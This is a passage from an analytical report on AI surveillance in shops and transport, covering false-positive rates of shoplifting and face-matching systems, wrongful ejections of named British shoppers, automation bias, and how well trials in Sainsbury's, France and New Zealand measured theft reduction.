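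Like ALERT's engineers, most researchers who study shoplifting detection rely on actors. Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2025) describe one collection of 900 videos in *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security*, in which boys acted out four prescribed ways of stealing in front of a single camera. Their own collection, PoseLift, comes from the security footage of a shop in the United States and contains 43 real thefts. It reduces each person to 17 points on the body so that researchers can share it without showing anyone's face.

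The detectors tested on PoseLift learn only from normal shopping and flag whatever departs from it. Their equal error rate was between 38% and 41%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of thefts a detector misses equals the share of innocent behaviour it flags. In the example shop, an f of 38% would mean 6 correct flags and about 380 false positives. That estimate is too harsh, because the researchers scored single frames of video, each a fifteenth of a second long, and a shop's system could wait for a run of suspicious frames before alerting anyone. Still, the best detector gave some of its most suspicious scores to a person who walked past a shelf, took out a phone and used it.

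The test also contained only 19 normal scenarios, each covering one person's movements until the tracker loses them, so these false-positive rates come from at most 19 innocent people. *Shopformer* (2025) evaluates a newer detector on PoseLift too, so its results have the same limit.

The same research group has since measured how much staged thefts overstate a detector's performance. In *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) had researchers act out 898 thefts in front of 15 shelves in a real shop. They compared how detectors did on these and on 53 real thefts that the shop's security team had found over two years. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random theft frame as more suspicious than a random normal frame. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

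The best detector scored 88% on the staged thefts and 61% on the real ones. After training on nearly 20 million frames of normal shopping from the same shop, it scored 87% and 63%. A weaker detector dropped from 75% to 58%, and a third was close to guessing on the staged thefts but reached 62% on the real ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that changes in the shop over the two years may explain part of the gap. The actors also spread their thefts evenly across the shop and across hiding methods, whereas the real thieves mostly kept to certain areas and preferred to hide items in their trousers.

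These scores are also a weak guide to false positives because they do not change with the base rate. A detector keeps the same score whether thefts are common or almost unknown, but its precision, the share of flagged frames that show theft, falls sharply when thefts are rare. Yao and colleagues also report average precision across thresholds, which does depend on the base rate. In their real-theft test, 44% of the frames show theft, so random guessing would score about 44%, and the best detector scored 38%. If the frame counts in the paper are the ones they scored, the frames the detector rated most suspicious were innocent more often than chance would predict. In a working shop, thefts would take up far less than 44% of the footage.

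The real thefts in each collection come from a shop with six cameras, apparently the same shop in both. The collections therefore can't be used to measure how well a detector would work in a pharmacy with two aisles or under a lower camera. Yao and colleagues expect a detector's performance to decline as layouts and cameras change, and propose retraining it every day or half-day on recent footage from the shop. The retrained detector outperformed one that was never retrained in 91.6% of their comparisons.

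The detector retrains only on frames that it already classifies as normal, so it may never learn to accept the movements of an innocent customer that it classifies as unusual, perhaps because of a walking frame or a tremor. The scores do not measure this effect. Yao and colleagues keep the threshold fixed and mix staged thefts into each round of training to prevent the detector from drifting, but they do not report whether it falsely flags some customers more often than others. Yagersew raises the same risk for body types and clothing, and recommends that shops test for it before they switch a system on.

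Nobody seems to have published an independent test of a commercial shoplifting detector, although New Zealand's privacy regulator has examined a supermarket trial of face matching. Green members of the French National Assembly cited the lack of evidence in *Amendement n° 11* (Chatelain, Regol and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the French data protection authority on Veesion. The authority found no sufficiently convincing proof that the benefit to shopkeepers outweighs the drawbacks of the many false alerts. The Assembly rejected the amendment, which would have required shops to show first that milder measures had failed.

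### What the Olympic cameras got wrong

The best field evidence on false positives comes from transport and policing. For the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, France allowed software to scan live security footage for eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned object or a person in a forbidden area. The law excluded face matching and any other use of biometric data. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the official evaluation of the trial, covers the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

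False positives varied enormously with the type of event:

| Operator, event and period | Flags | False positives | Share false | Flags that staff found relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, abandoned objects, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| SNCF, abandoned objects, Olympics | 270 | 168 | 62% | 21 |
| SNCF, entry to a forbidden area, all 56 days of use | 893 | 233 | 26% | not reported |
| RATP, entry to a forbidden area, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
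| RATP, dense crowds, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| Paris police, dense crowds, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% | not reported separately |

Detecting abandoned objects is the closest match to item tracking, since the software has to decide whether a bag still has an owner. It did this without identifying anybody, by checking whether a person was near the bag. It flagged the bag if the owner sat just outside the picture or wore clothes the same colour as the floor. It could miss an abandoned bag if a stranger stopped beside it. At SNCF's stations, 94 of the 168 false positives were station furniture, and another 35 were puddles, reflections and similar effects of the surroundings. The software sometimes mistook people sitting still, notably homeless people, for objects.

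Some other events were even harder to detect. In Cannes, software for detecting firearms flagged an outstretched arm and a person scratching their nose, and missed some weapons that police officers wore close to the body. Software for detecting falls identified the pavement as a person. The Paris police dropped fall detection after the initial set-up.

Detecting that someone has crossed a line on the floor is much easier than detecting what they intend. Shoplifting detection has to recognise small, often half-hidden hand movements, so it is probably closer in difficulty to detecting firearms than to detecting entry into forbidden areas. This is an inference, because the French trial did not cover shops.

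The number of false flags also depends on how the operator or supplier defines "false". The Comité d'évaluation separates technical false positives, where the software misread the picture, from operational ones, where it worked as configured but staff had no use for the result. Of SNCF's 270 flags for abandoned objects, 102 were technically correct, but 81 of those concerned cleaning equipment. The railway could therefore report a precision of 38%, or of 8% if it excluded the cleaning equipment. Shop suppliers can make a similar choice. If a customer puts a bottle into a bag and later pays for it, a supplier may count the flag as correct because the software identified the gesture correctly.

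These figures give only precision. To work out d, the operators would have had to know how many real events the software missed, and to work out f, how many innocent events it analysed. To count these, people would have had to look through all the footage, or at least a sample. The committee repeatedly asked for samples, but only some operators took any, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to test the software by leaving a bag on the floor on purpose. For one site, the police checked at the committee's request and found that the two patrols the software had flagged were the only ones to pass that day.

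The Sénat, France's upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the technology or giving it up. *Améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l'usage d'outils numériques* (Midy, 2026) reports that a bill for the 2030 Winter Games provided for a second trial under the same rules until the end of 2027. Midy, a member of the National Assembly, also proposed a trial in shops with its own evaluation committee. Such a committee will have the same gap in its data unless it can make shops count missed thefts.

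### Complaints from the tills

The public evidence on self-checkout errors consists mostly of employees' accounts and includes no error rate. Walmart, the American supermarket chain, began using Everseen's cameras in 2017 and later had them in thousands of shops. In 2020, anonymous workers told *WIRED* that the system mistook harmless behaviour for theft and often failed to stop real theft. Some staff called it "NeverSeen", according to Slashdot's *Walmart Employees Are Out To Show Its Anti-Shoplifting AI Doesn't Work*.

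Internal emails support part of these workers' account, although the workers had a grievance. HuffPost reporters saw emails in which head-office employees discussed the system's errors, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The system flagged items that customers had scanned properly, and staff then stepped in unnecessarily. During the pandemic, some employees wondered whether Walmart should switch it off to keep people apart. In Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*, a company spokesperson replied that staff could ask customers to step back while they dealt with the till, which addresses the worry about infection but not the error rate.

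Other Walmart workers were more positive. Seven current and former employees told the news site Insider that the technology was very effective at finding missed scans, although approaching customers could lead to tense confrontations, according to Best Life's *Walmart Employees Slam "Really Uncomfortable" Self-Checkout Experience*.

Both groups may be right. Customers forget to scan things much more often than they steal, so a flag that means "this item did not scan" will be correct more often than one that means "this person is stealing". If an honest customer overlooks a tin of tomatoes, the supplier counts the flag as correct, but an employee who treats the customer as a thief is making a false accusation. The accounts from 2020 are also old for this kind of software, and Everseen's current systems may make fewer mistakes.

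### Fewer false positives, more misses

A higher threshold removes false positives and some correct flags with them. In the example shop, with 1,000 visits and 10 thefts, three settings of one system could look like this (all the rates are assumptions):

| Threshold | d | f | Correct flags | False positives | Missed thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 1 |
| Medium | 70% | 2% | 7 | 20 | 3 |
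| High | 40% | 0.3% | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The right row depends on how many flags staff can handle. A shop with a guard who has time to watch clips may prefer the medium setting, while a pharmacist working alone behind the counter could not cope with more than a few flags a day.

Yao and colleagues looked for a rule that would set the threshold automatically. A common choice is the setting with the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. F1 ignores the innocent people whom the software correctly leaves alone, so it does not directly control the false-positive rate. They therefore added a third part, specificity, which is 1 − f, and took the harmonic mean of all three:

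$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{precision}}+\frac{1}{d}+\frac{1}{1-f}}$$

A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a threshold that catches every thief but flags half the customers scores poorly. Thresholds chosen this way did better than F1 thresholds in 9 of 12 comparisons. But precision depends on how common theft is, so a shop that tunes its threshold on footage with far more theft than usual will set it too low. When Yao and colleagues readjusted the threshold after each round of retraining, overall scores rose by 1 to 2%, but the false-positive rate varied considerably between periods.

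The operators in the French trial often solved the problem by setting thresholds very high. RATP set the speed that counts as a crowd movement so high that it received no crowd-movement flags during the Olympics. Cannes received no flags for dense crowds during its film festival, for a similar reason. SNCF reports a precision of 100% for dense crowds, based on five flags. These figures don't show how many dangerous crowds the software would have missed.

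Suppliers can reply that a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it, and this does help. If an employee in the example shop watches every clip at the medium setting, dismisses 16 of the 20 false positives and keeps all 7 correct flags, about two in three of the remaining flags are right. But the employee has still looked closely at 20 innocent customers, and the check only works when the clip shows the mistake, which isn't the case after an identity switch at a checkpoint, when the clip of the pick-up looks convincing.

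The check also depends on staff who keep paying attention, and too many false alarms can lead them to ignore later ones, a tendency called alarm fatigue. During the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms, or about two a minute if it ran only for the festival's twelve days. One municipal police officer per shift was on duty to handle them. The officers handled 25,639, none of which required anyone to go and look. The rest, almost a third, went unhandled. If a shop system flagged 70% of thefts and staff handled the same share of its flags as the Cannes officers did, fewer than half of the thefts would come to anyone's attention.

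The number of flags seems to affect staff's acceptance of errors at least as much as precision does. SNCF received 1,552 flags in 56 days, about 28 a day, and its staff accepted the false positives well, even though two in three flags for abandoned objects were wrong. Nearly all the SNCF and RATP staff whom the Comité d'évaluation met wanted to keep the system. In the early tests, the large number of useless flags discouraged some police in Paris and Cannes, but their opinion improved later. For its Christmas market, Cannes chose better-placed cameras and raised the threshold, and officers found the flags more sensible, though still full of errors. Officers went out to check only one flag, and found a blunt sword that somebody had won at the funfair.

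## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

The police in Cannes could dismiss a false alarm without leaving their screens, but a shop employee who receives one is often a few metres from the customer and has to decide quickly whether to walk over. In the US, the FTC, the consumer-protection agency, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over false face matches. The most detailed recent accounts of wrongful stops come from British shops that use face matching, where several people went to the press after staff threw them out.

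### From the alert to the customer

Retail Optimiser, a trade news site, reports that cameras in a Facewatch shop send images to central servers and that staff receive an alert within seconds. Two matching programs check the face in turn before a person reviews the result, according to the SmarterArticles blog essay *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). An employee then has to find the right customer in the aisles.

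If an alert arrives just as a customer enters the shop, staff could take several minutes to check it. A clip of a flagged gesture leaves less time, because the customer may already be leaving. At a self-checkout, the till can hold the payment until someone clears the missed scan. A passenger who has picked up the wrong bag could disappear into the departure hall within a minute, so an officer would probably have to stop the passenger before looking at the footage.

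Staff may only watch a customer who is wrongly flagged. Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft* reports that shoppers told *The Guardian* that guards had followed them around. Staff can also ask to see a bag, refuse to serve the customer, order them out, ban them or call the police. In England and Wales, staff need no evidence for most of this. A shop is private property, and its owner can withdraw a customer's permission to be there without giving a reason, unless the real reason is one that equality law forbids, such as race or disability. Guards have no special power to search anyone, so a customer can refuse a search, though many probably don't know that.

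A false match can affect someone beyond the shop where it happens. In February 2024 staff at a Home Bargains in Manchester accused a 19-year-old known as Sara of shoplifting, searched her bag and removed her from the shop. The false match also barred her from other shops that use the software, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). Since 23 October 2026 Facewatch has been testing a service that turns incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for police forces, but it won't say which forces take part, SmarterArticles reports.

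Airport staff have much more power than shop staff over the people they watch. TSA officers can search a traveller's bags and body as a condition of flying. They cannot arrest anyone, so they call the police if they suspect a crime.

### Five stops in British shops

On 29 April 2025 Byron Long, 66, went into the B&M store at Cardiff Bay Retail Park. An employee called him a thief in front of other customers and told him to leave, saying he had stolen goods worth £75 on 9 April. CCTV from that day showed him paying for his only purchase, £7 worth of cat treats. Shipton (2025), in *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology*, reports that B&M apologised, confirmed that his data was no longer on the system and offered a £25 voucher, which Long rejected as an insult. Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted the report. By September neither company had explained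 to Long how he came to be on the list. Biometric Update suggests that somebody else's transaction may have been linked to the incident.

Warren Rajah, 42, had shopped at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, for ten years. In early 2026 two managers and a security guard surrounded him in an aisle. They asked for his "bar code", and Rajah, who had no idea what they meant, showed them his loyalty card, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*. They took his shopping and walked him out. The facial recognition system had flagged a different customer. Paul's *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket* quotes both Sainsbury's and Facewatch, the facial recognition company, as saying that staff had approached the wrong person. Facewatch found that Rajah was not in its database and had never triggered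 an alert. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him £75 in vouchers.

In February 2026 staff at a Home Bargains in Chester told Ian Clayton, 67, to leave because Facewatch's facial recognition system had linked him to a theft. Donaldson (2026), in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*, reports that Facewatch later sent him a photograph and the accusation that he had hidden items in a bag. After a review, Facewatch told him that he should not have been on its system and deleted his details. Home Bargains declined to comment, and Clayton was still asking it for an apology.

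On 7 November 2026, Sainsbury's made a mistake much like the one with Rajah. Monia Indge, 58, a former teacher with terminal cancer, was shopping with her husband in Bromley when an employee ordered her to leave. Security guards escorted her out without explanation, and she learned that the chain had banned her from all its shops. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that an employee had confused her with the person in a Facewatch alert. Two weeks earlier, staff at the Canada Water branch had asked Oleh Sinkevych, 44, to leave and refused to tell him why. Sainsbury's offered each of them a £150 voucher.

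### Few reports from tills and gesture software

All of these stops began with face matching, including one that looks like a self-checkout error. In August 2026 security staff at the Dulwich branch of Sainsbury's refused to serve Matt Arnold while he waited at a self-checkout. They had acted on an alert about an alleged incident earlier that week, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Facewatch told Arnold the next day that removing him was a mistake, and Sainsbury's suspended the system in that shop.

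Nobody seems to have published a comparable account, with a name, a date and a shop, of a wrongful stop that began with gesture software or a camera over a till. The closest evidence comes from Walmart workers, who described needless interventions but named no customers. There are also no known cases involving item tracking at checkpoints, which is unsurprising because the technology is still being researched and piloted.

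Such stops may still be common. When an employee asks a customer to open a bag, the customer usually cannot tell whether software prompted the request, even if a notice at the door mentions the cameras. The encounter may end in a minute and leave nothing to complain about. Stops caused by face matching are easier to trace because there is a watchlist entry and a company to write to, so the public record probably overstates their share of wrongful stops.

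### Was it human error?

Facewatch and the shops have nearly always said that the technology worked and a person made a mistake. Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, called the three errors in *The Guardian*'s report "extremely rare" compared with more than 500,000 alerts a year, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*.

As a description of which part failed, this is mostly right:

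| What went wrong | Cases | What more accurate face matching would change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approached someone the alert did not concern | Rajah, Indge, Sinkevych | Nothing |
| The watchlist contained an innocent person | Long, Clayton | It would flag the same innocent person more reliably |
| The software confused two faces | Sara, according to Big Brother Watch | Fewer such stops |

Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. If this is the share of alerts that show the right face, 500,000 alerts a year would include about 100 that show the wrong one. The figure also does not count cases where the face is right but the allegation is false, or where an employee approaches the wrong person. By June 2025, more than 35 people had contacted Big Brother Watch after being wrongly flagged, according to its *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025). The group campaigns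 for a ban, and its number includes only people who came forward, so it does not show how often wrongful flags happen. Fisher's three errors do not show this either, because they are only the cases that one newspaper found.

The companies also present the human check as part of the product. Sainsbury's says that trained managers review every match. Facewatch promises in *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* that it reviews every incident to make sure that a witness statement shows an offence and reasonable grounds for suspicion. But when Long asked about checks, Facewatch replied that users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit. Either nobody at Facewatch reviewed his entry, or a reviewer approved an allegation that the shop's own CCTV contradicted. By November 2026 the company had accepted some responsibility for making the human check work, though it still said that its system had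 flagged the right people in the Indge and Sinkevych cases.

Some false watchlist entries may be deliberate. Retail Systems mentions a whistleblower who claimed that shop or security staff had added people maliciously.

Staff at Sainsbury's picked out the wrong person, but they would not have approached Rajah that day if an alert had not sent them looking for somebody. The companies could fairly argue that guards threw out the wrong people long before this software existed, when they worked from memory or from photographs pinned up in a back room. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without the software.

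The flag may also have made the mistake more likely. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They missed events that the computer failed to point out, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though the instruments showed the correct information. Volunteers without the computer did better at monitoring.

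An experiment with faces comes closer to the situation in a shop. In 2020 John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already decided whether the faces matched. This did not make the volunteers any worse at telling faces apart, but it changed how similar two faces had to look before they called them the same. The effect was the same whether the earlier decision supposedly came from a computer or a person, so the danger may lie in having a suggestion at all.

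Experience may not make people much better at checking the matches that face-matching software suggests. In 2015 David White and colleagues found that passport officers who used such software in their daily work did no better than students, though specialist examiners did considerably better. A shop manager with some training is unlikely to do as well as those examiners.

Automation bias fits the Long and Clayton cases best, because staff there seem to have accepted the system's information about a customer. It fits Rajah's case less well, since the software had not flagged him. According to SmarterArticles, one employee looked back and forth between a phone and Rajah's face before nodding to colleagues. If so, staff did check, but the check failed. Someone who has just learned that a thief is in the building may accept a moderate resemblance. Sinkevych thinks the software leads staff to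 "switch off their own judgement". No experiment with shop staff seems to have tested this.

A police case shows more clearly how people can trust a match over what they can see. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury for a burglary about 100 miles away. He expected to be released quickly because he looked different from the man on the CCTV. He also offered evidence that he had work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but officers took him into custody anyway.

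### Who carries the burden

Race is the only characteristic for which anyone has measured a large difference in false matches, though not in shops. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested face matching and found false-positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports these figures alongside cases from shops. But the response to the test from the Home Office, the interior ministry, referred to "search results", meaning police searches of stored pictures. Shops may use different software with different settings. The ministry has also acknowledged that the cameras misidentify women more often than men.

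Rajah, who is of Asian descent, has pointed out that cameras read darker features less accurately. That can't explain his own case, because the software did not match his face to anything. Bias in the human check could have played a part, since many experiments have found that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, but whether it did is unknown.

Many of the people wrongly flagged in reported British cases seem to be older. The press or campaigners gave ages for eight of them, and five were over 55. Those five include a 56-year-old former police officer, whose case appears in Big Brother Watch's *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* (2026), and a 64-year-old woman whom Home Bargains accused of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1. Eight people are too few to show anything about error rates. Older people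 may also be more likely to complain, or journalists and campaigners may be more likely to publicise their cases.

There are good reasons to expect cameras to wrongly flag disabled people, parents with prams and people who move unusually, but there are no measurements from shops. A parent who puts a packet in the basket under a pram makes much the same movement as someone hiding it in a bag, and so does a wheelchair user who puts shopping on their lap. Someone with diabetes may reach under their clothes to adjust an insulin pump. A shop could measure the problem cheaply by asking people like these to shop normally in front of the cameras and counting the flags.

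Airports have the same gap. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that TSA did not collect the data needed to determine whether its screening sends some groups for extra checks more often than others. Passengers with disabilities, religious headwear or certain hairstyles had long complained that it does. The audit covered body scanners and other existing procedures rather than tracking, but TSA would need such data to detect a disparity in a new system too.

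Even if everyone were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, some people would be harmed more than others. Long's mental health was already fragile when the employee called him a thief. He also had a police caution for something unrelated to theft, and Big Brother Watch argued to the regulator that a false allegation of shoplifting could have raised his risk of arrest. Indge has little time left to live, and she spent some of it clearing her name.

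### How to clear a name

People usually learn that they are on a watchlist when staff throw them out of a shop. The shop should display a notice about face matching, but the automatic doors at the Cardiff B&M hid it, according to the complaint about Long's case. Staff then refer the person to Facewatch. Rajah got a sign and an email address, and Indge had to scan a code on a poster in the window. SmarterArticles reports that Clayton rang the number on the poster and reached a recording that told him to send an email.

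The next step is a subject access request, a demand under data protection law for the personal data an organisation holds about someone. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* advises people to start with one, because it is often the only way to learn what they are accused of. An organisation normally has a month to answer. Clayton got no answers by phone or email, and could confirm that Facewatch had wrongly linked him to a theft only after making this request.

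To make the request, Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport. The company has a reason to ask for these, because an entry may have no name and sending it to the wrong person would be a further breach of privacy. Still, it is odd that Facewatch held no record of Rajah until he had to send these documents to prove that it should not have one. Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026) makes the same objection about a woman whom the system wrongly listed for stealing shoes the year before.

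Response times vary. Arnold had an answer the next day, but Indge waited ten days for an apology. Companies that admit the error usually apologise and offer a voucher. Sainsbury's offered Rajah £75 early in the year and has offered £150 to the others since August.

Someone who is wrongly flagged can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, or go to court, as Sara did. The ICO expects people to complain to the retailer first. Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO on Long's behalf in 2025, and in February 2026, more than nine months after the incident, the ICO was still gathering information from B&M and Facewatch, according to *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026). In 2023 the ICO had warned Facewatch that it might reopen an earlier investigation if there were further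 incidents.

When gesture software or a self-checkout wrongly flags a customer, there is normally no entry to remove. The customer can ask for the video under the same law, but only while the shop still has it.

Air travellers in the United States who repeatedly face extra screening or trouble boarding, for instance because their name resembles one on a government watchlist, can use the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). They fill in an online form and supply a copy of an identity document. DHS reviews the records and issues a redress number, which the traveller adds to future bookings so that the airline check can distinguish them from the person on the list. DHS usually neither confirms nor denies that someone is on a list, though since 2015 it has told US citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding whether they are on the No Fly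 List.

The programme would do little to help Ana and Ben, the two passengers whose labels the software swapped in the checkpoint example. Their names had nothing to do with the error, and a redress number would not stop the tracker from confusing them again on their next trip. They would need an officer to immediately replay the footage from the loading end of the belt. Afterwards they could complain to TSA, or file a claim against the government if a bag had gone missing. Proving what went wrong would be harder if the system had already deleted their temporary identifiers, as privacy rules would encourage.

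### The smaller costs

Most wrong flags probably lead to something much milder than ejection, such as a bag check or an employee hovering nearby. In the example shop from the last section, the medium threshold produced about 20 false positives per 1,000 visits. If staff spent two minutes with each of these customers, innocent people would lose 40 minutes in all. That total is trivial, but it is a poor measure of embarrassment. Rajah minded most that staff walked him out in front of people from his neighborhood.

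People can remain anxious about shopping after they are wrongly flagged. In TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, one man says he was scared to go into a shop after Home Bargains staff wrongly accused him. In Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone”* (2025), the daughter of the woman with the paracetamol says her mother is afraid to shop alone. Long became anxious whenever he went shopping and had not returned to the Cardiff B&M by September 2025.

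Wrongly flagged customers who stay away can also distort the figures that shops use to judge the technology. Sainsbury's reports that 92% of the offenders its system identified did not come back. A customer wrongly put on the list who, like Long, never returned would count as a deterred thief in such a figure.

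## Does the monitoring reduce theft or improve security?

Checking all of a shop's customers intrudes on everyone, so it is proportionate only if it achieves something that a milder measure would not. Deciding whether a shop should do it therefore requires knowing both how much theft or violence the cameras prevent and how much an extra guard or a locked cabinet would prevent. Shops publish many figures about their cameras but hardly any about the alternatives.

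### What retailers report

The best-known British figures come from a very small trial. In September 2025 Sainsbury's began testing Facewatch's live face matching in a superstore in south-east London and a convenience shop in Bath. According to Retail Systems' *Sainsbury's trials facial recognition to deter repeat shoplifters*, the trial was planned to last eight weeks. The company's statement, *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), reports 46% less "theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour" in the trial shops and says 92% of offenders did not return. It mentions no comparison shops and does not give the number of incidents. Because the 46% figure combines theft with abuse, theft alone may have fallen by much more or much less.

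The 92% figure is hard to interpret. A shop infers that someone has stayed away when the software does not match their face again, so thieves who return with their face covered count as deterred. Others would not have come back within eight weeks anyway. Sainsbury's could estimate how many by running the software in some shops without sending flags to staff, but it would then be scanning customers there without protecting anyone.

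Suppliers make larger claims. Nick Fisher of Facewatch says the company helped British retailers prevent an estimated £64 million of theft in twelve months, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. At the company's recent rate of alerts, that is roughly £100 to £130 per alert. For the estimate to be right, almost every alert must have stopped a theft of that size, or a smaller number must have stopped much bigger ones. Veesion advertises a cut in theft losses of "up to 60%", which at most describes the results of its best customers.

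In 2023 Facewatch reported that crime had risen by 1.4% in shops with its system and by 44.1% in shops without it, according to Retail Gazette. The gap is large, but the two groups may have differed in many other ways. A shop that pays for face matching probably takes theft seriously, and may also have hired guards or moved its spirits behind the counter.

The French evidence consists of individual shopkeepers' accounts. Arul Judson, who runs a supermarket, recalls losing nearly €60,000 in the first year without the software and says that losses have since fallen by about half, according to Farrant's article for Euronews (2026). Latifa Gharbi, the Paris pharmacist, estimates that the software saves €4,000 a year. It costs €2,400 a year, so the net gain is about €1,600 unless the estimate already allows for the fee. Gharbi also avoids paying a guard, which probably saves far more. The lower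 cost is a good business reason to replace a guard with a camera, but nobody knows which would have stopped more theft.

### What a before-and-after figure can hide

A chain is likely to try new cameras where theft has just been at its worst, and theft there would probably have fallen without them. Suppose a chain has 300 shops that each average 20 incidents every eight weeks, and their counts differ only by chance. In any eight weeks, the two worst shops will have about 33 incidents each. If the chain installs cameras in those two, their counts will probably return to about 20, a fall of roughly 40%, even if the cameras have no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect would be smaller in practice, because some shops always have more theft than others. But Sainsbury's does not explain in its statement how it chose its two shops, so regression to the mean could account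 for part of the 46%.

Other measures can also affect the result. Sainsbury's lists body cameras, security officers, store detectives, entry barriers and protective screens among its recent investments in safety. If one of the trial shops also got a new guard or barrier that autumn, the 46% figure includes its effect.

Monitoring may also displace theft, as thieves move to another shop. When that happens, the first shop gains but the public does not, and the loss may fall on a corner shop that cannot afford cameras. Sainsbury's extended the system to five more London shops in January, partly to learn what happens when several shops in an area adopt it at once. This could help measure displacement if the chain also looked at neighbouring shops without the system.

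National trends can make the same cameras look effective or ineffective. EMARKETER's *AI is rewiring retail security* cites National Retail Federation figures showing that American retailers had 12.4% fewer shoplifting incidents in 2025 than in 2024, and 8.1% less merchandise theft. An American shop that installed cameras in early 2025 and then recorded 12% fewer thefts would only have matched the average. Cameras may have contributed to that average, but Mike Halbouni, a security-camera expert quoted in the article, credits technology and staff training together, and the national figures don't show how much each contributed. In England and Wales, where recorded shoplifting rose by 13% in the year to June 2025, a shop with no change would have done better than average.

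### New Zealand's comparison shops

A trial in New Zealand came closer to measuring the effect of the cameras themselves. Foodstuffs North Island, a co-operative with more than 300 supermarkets, used live face matching in 25 of them from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner, the national data protection regulator, had recommended a trial and monitored it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. Each shop kept its own watchlist of people who had been violent or abusive there, had stolen high-value goods or had returned in breach of a ban. Two trained employees were supposed to confirm a match before anyone approached the customer.

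The trial also had shops without face matching for comparison. Subtracting the change in those shops from the change in the trial shops removes national trends from the result. If incidents rise by 10% in the comparison shops and fall by 6% in the trial shops, the estimated effect of the cameras is a reduction of about 16 percentage points. This mattered a great deal in the New Zealand trial because recorded incidents across all the co-operative's shops were 41% higher in July to September 2024 than a year earlier. A plain before-and-after figure might have hidden a real benefit.

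The trial's design weakened as it went on, according to the Commissioner's full report, which Sagen cites in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest article for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties. The comparison shops lost interest and reported less regularly, so the evaluator changed the method during the trial. Nobody had assigned the shops to the two groups at random, either. Missing reports from the comparison shops would look like a fall in crime there, which would make the cameras seem less effective than they were. But an evaluator who picks a new method after seeing some of the data can also unintentionally choose one that exaggerates the cameras' benefit.

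Scarlatti, the analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that face matching reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. The reduction was equivalent to about 100 events, including assaults and abuse, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. Scarlatti attributed about half of it to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away.

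Foodstuffs' summary gives no margin of error, but a rough one can be calculated from its numbers. If 100 events are 16% of what would otherwise have happened, the 25 shops had about 525 events with the cameras and would have had about 625 without them. Counts of that size vary by chance by about 45 in either direction, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. The real range is wider, because Scarlatti had to estimate what would have happened without the cameras. Scoop's *Foodstuffs North Island's Facial Recognition Trial Ends* gave an early estimate of 130 events avoided, and Foodstuffs now gives about 115 for the trial period.

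The cameras scanned faces 225,972,004 times, including repeat scans of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts. There were about 130,000 scans for each alert and over two million for each serious event avoided. Each shop received only two or three alerts a week, few enough to avoid the alarm fatigue that set in at Cannes. The public broadcaster RNZ (2024) reported that staff asked the person to leave in just under half of the cases, watched them in about a quarter and did nothing in another quarter.

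How often staff got the wrong person depends on what counts as an error:

| What is counted | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs' early count of mistaken identity | 5 | 0.3% |
| Wrong person approached, according to Scarlatti | 9 | 0.5% |
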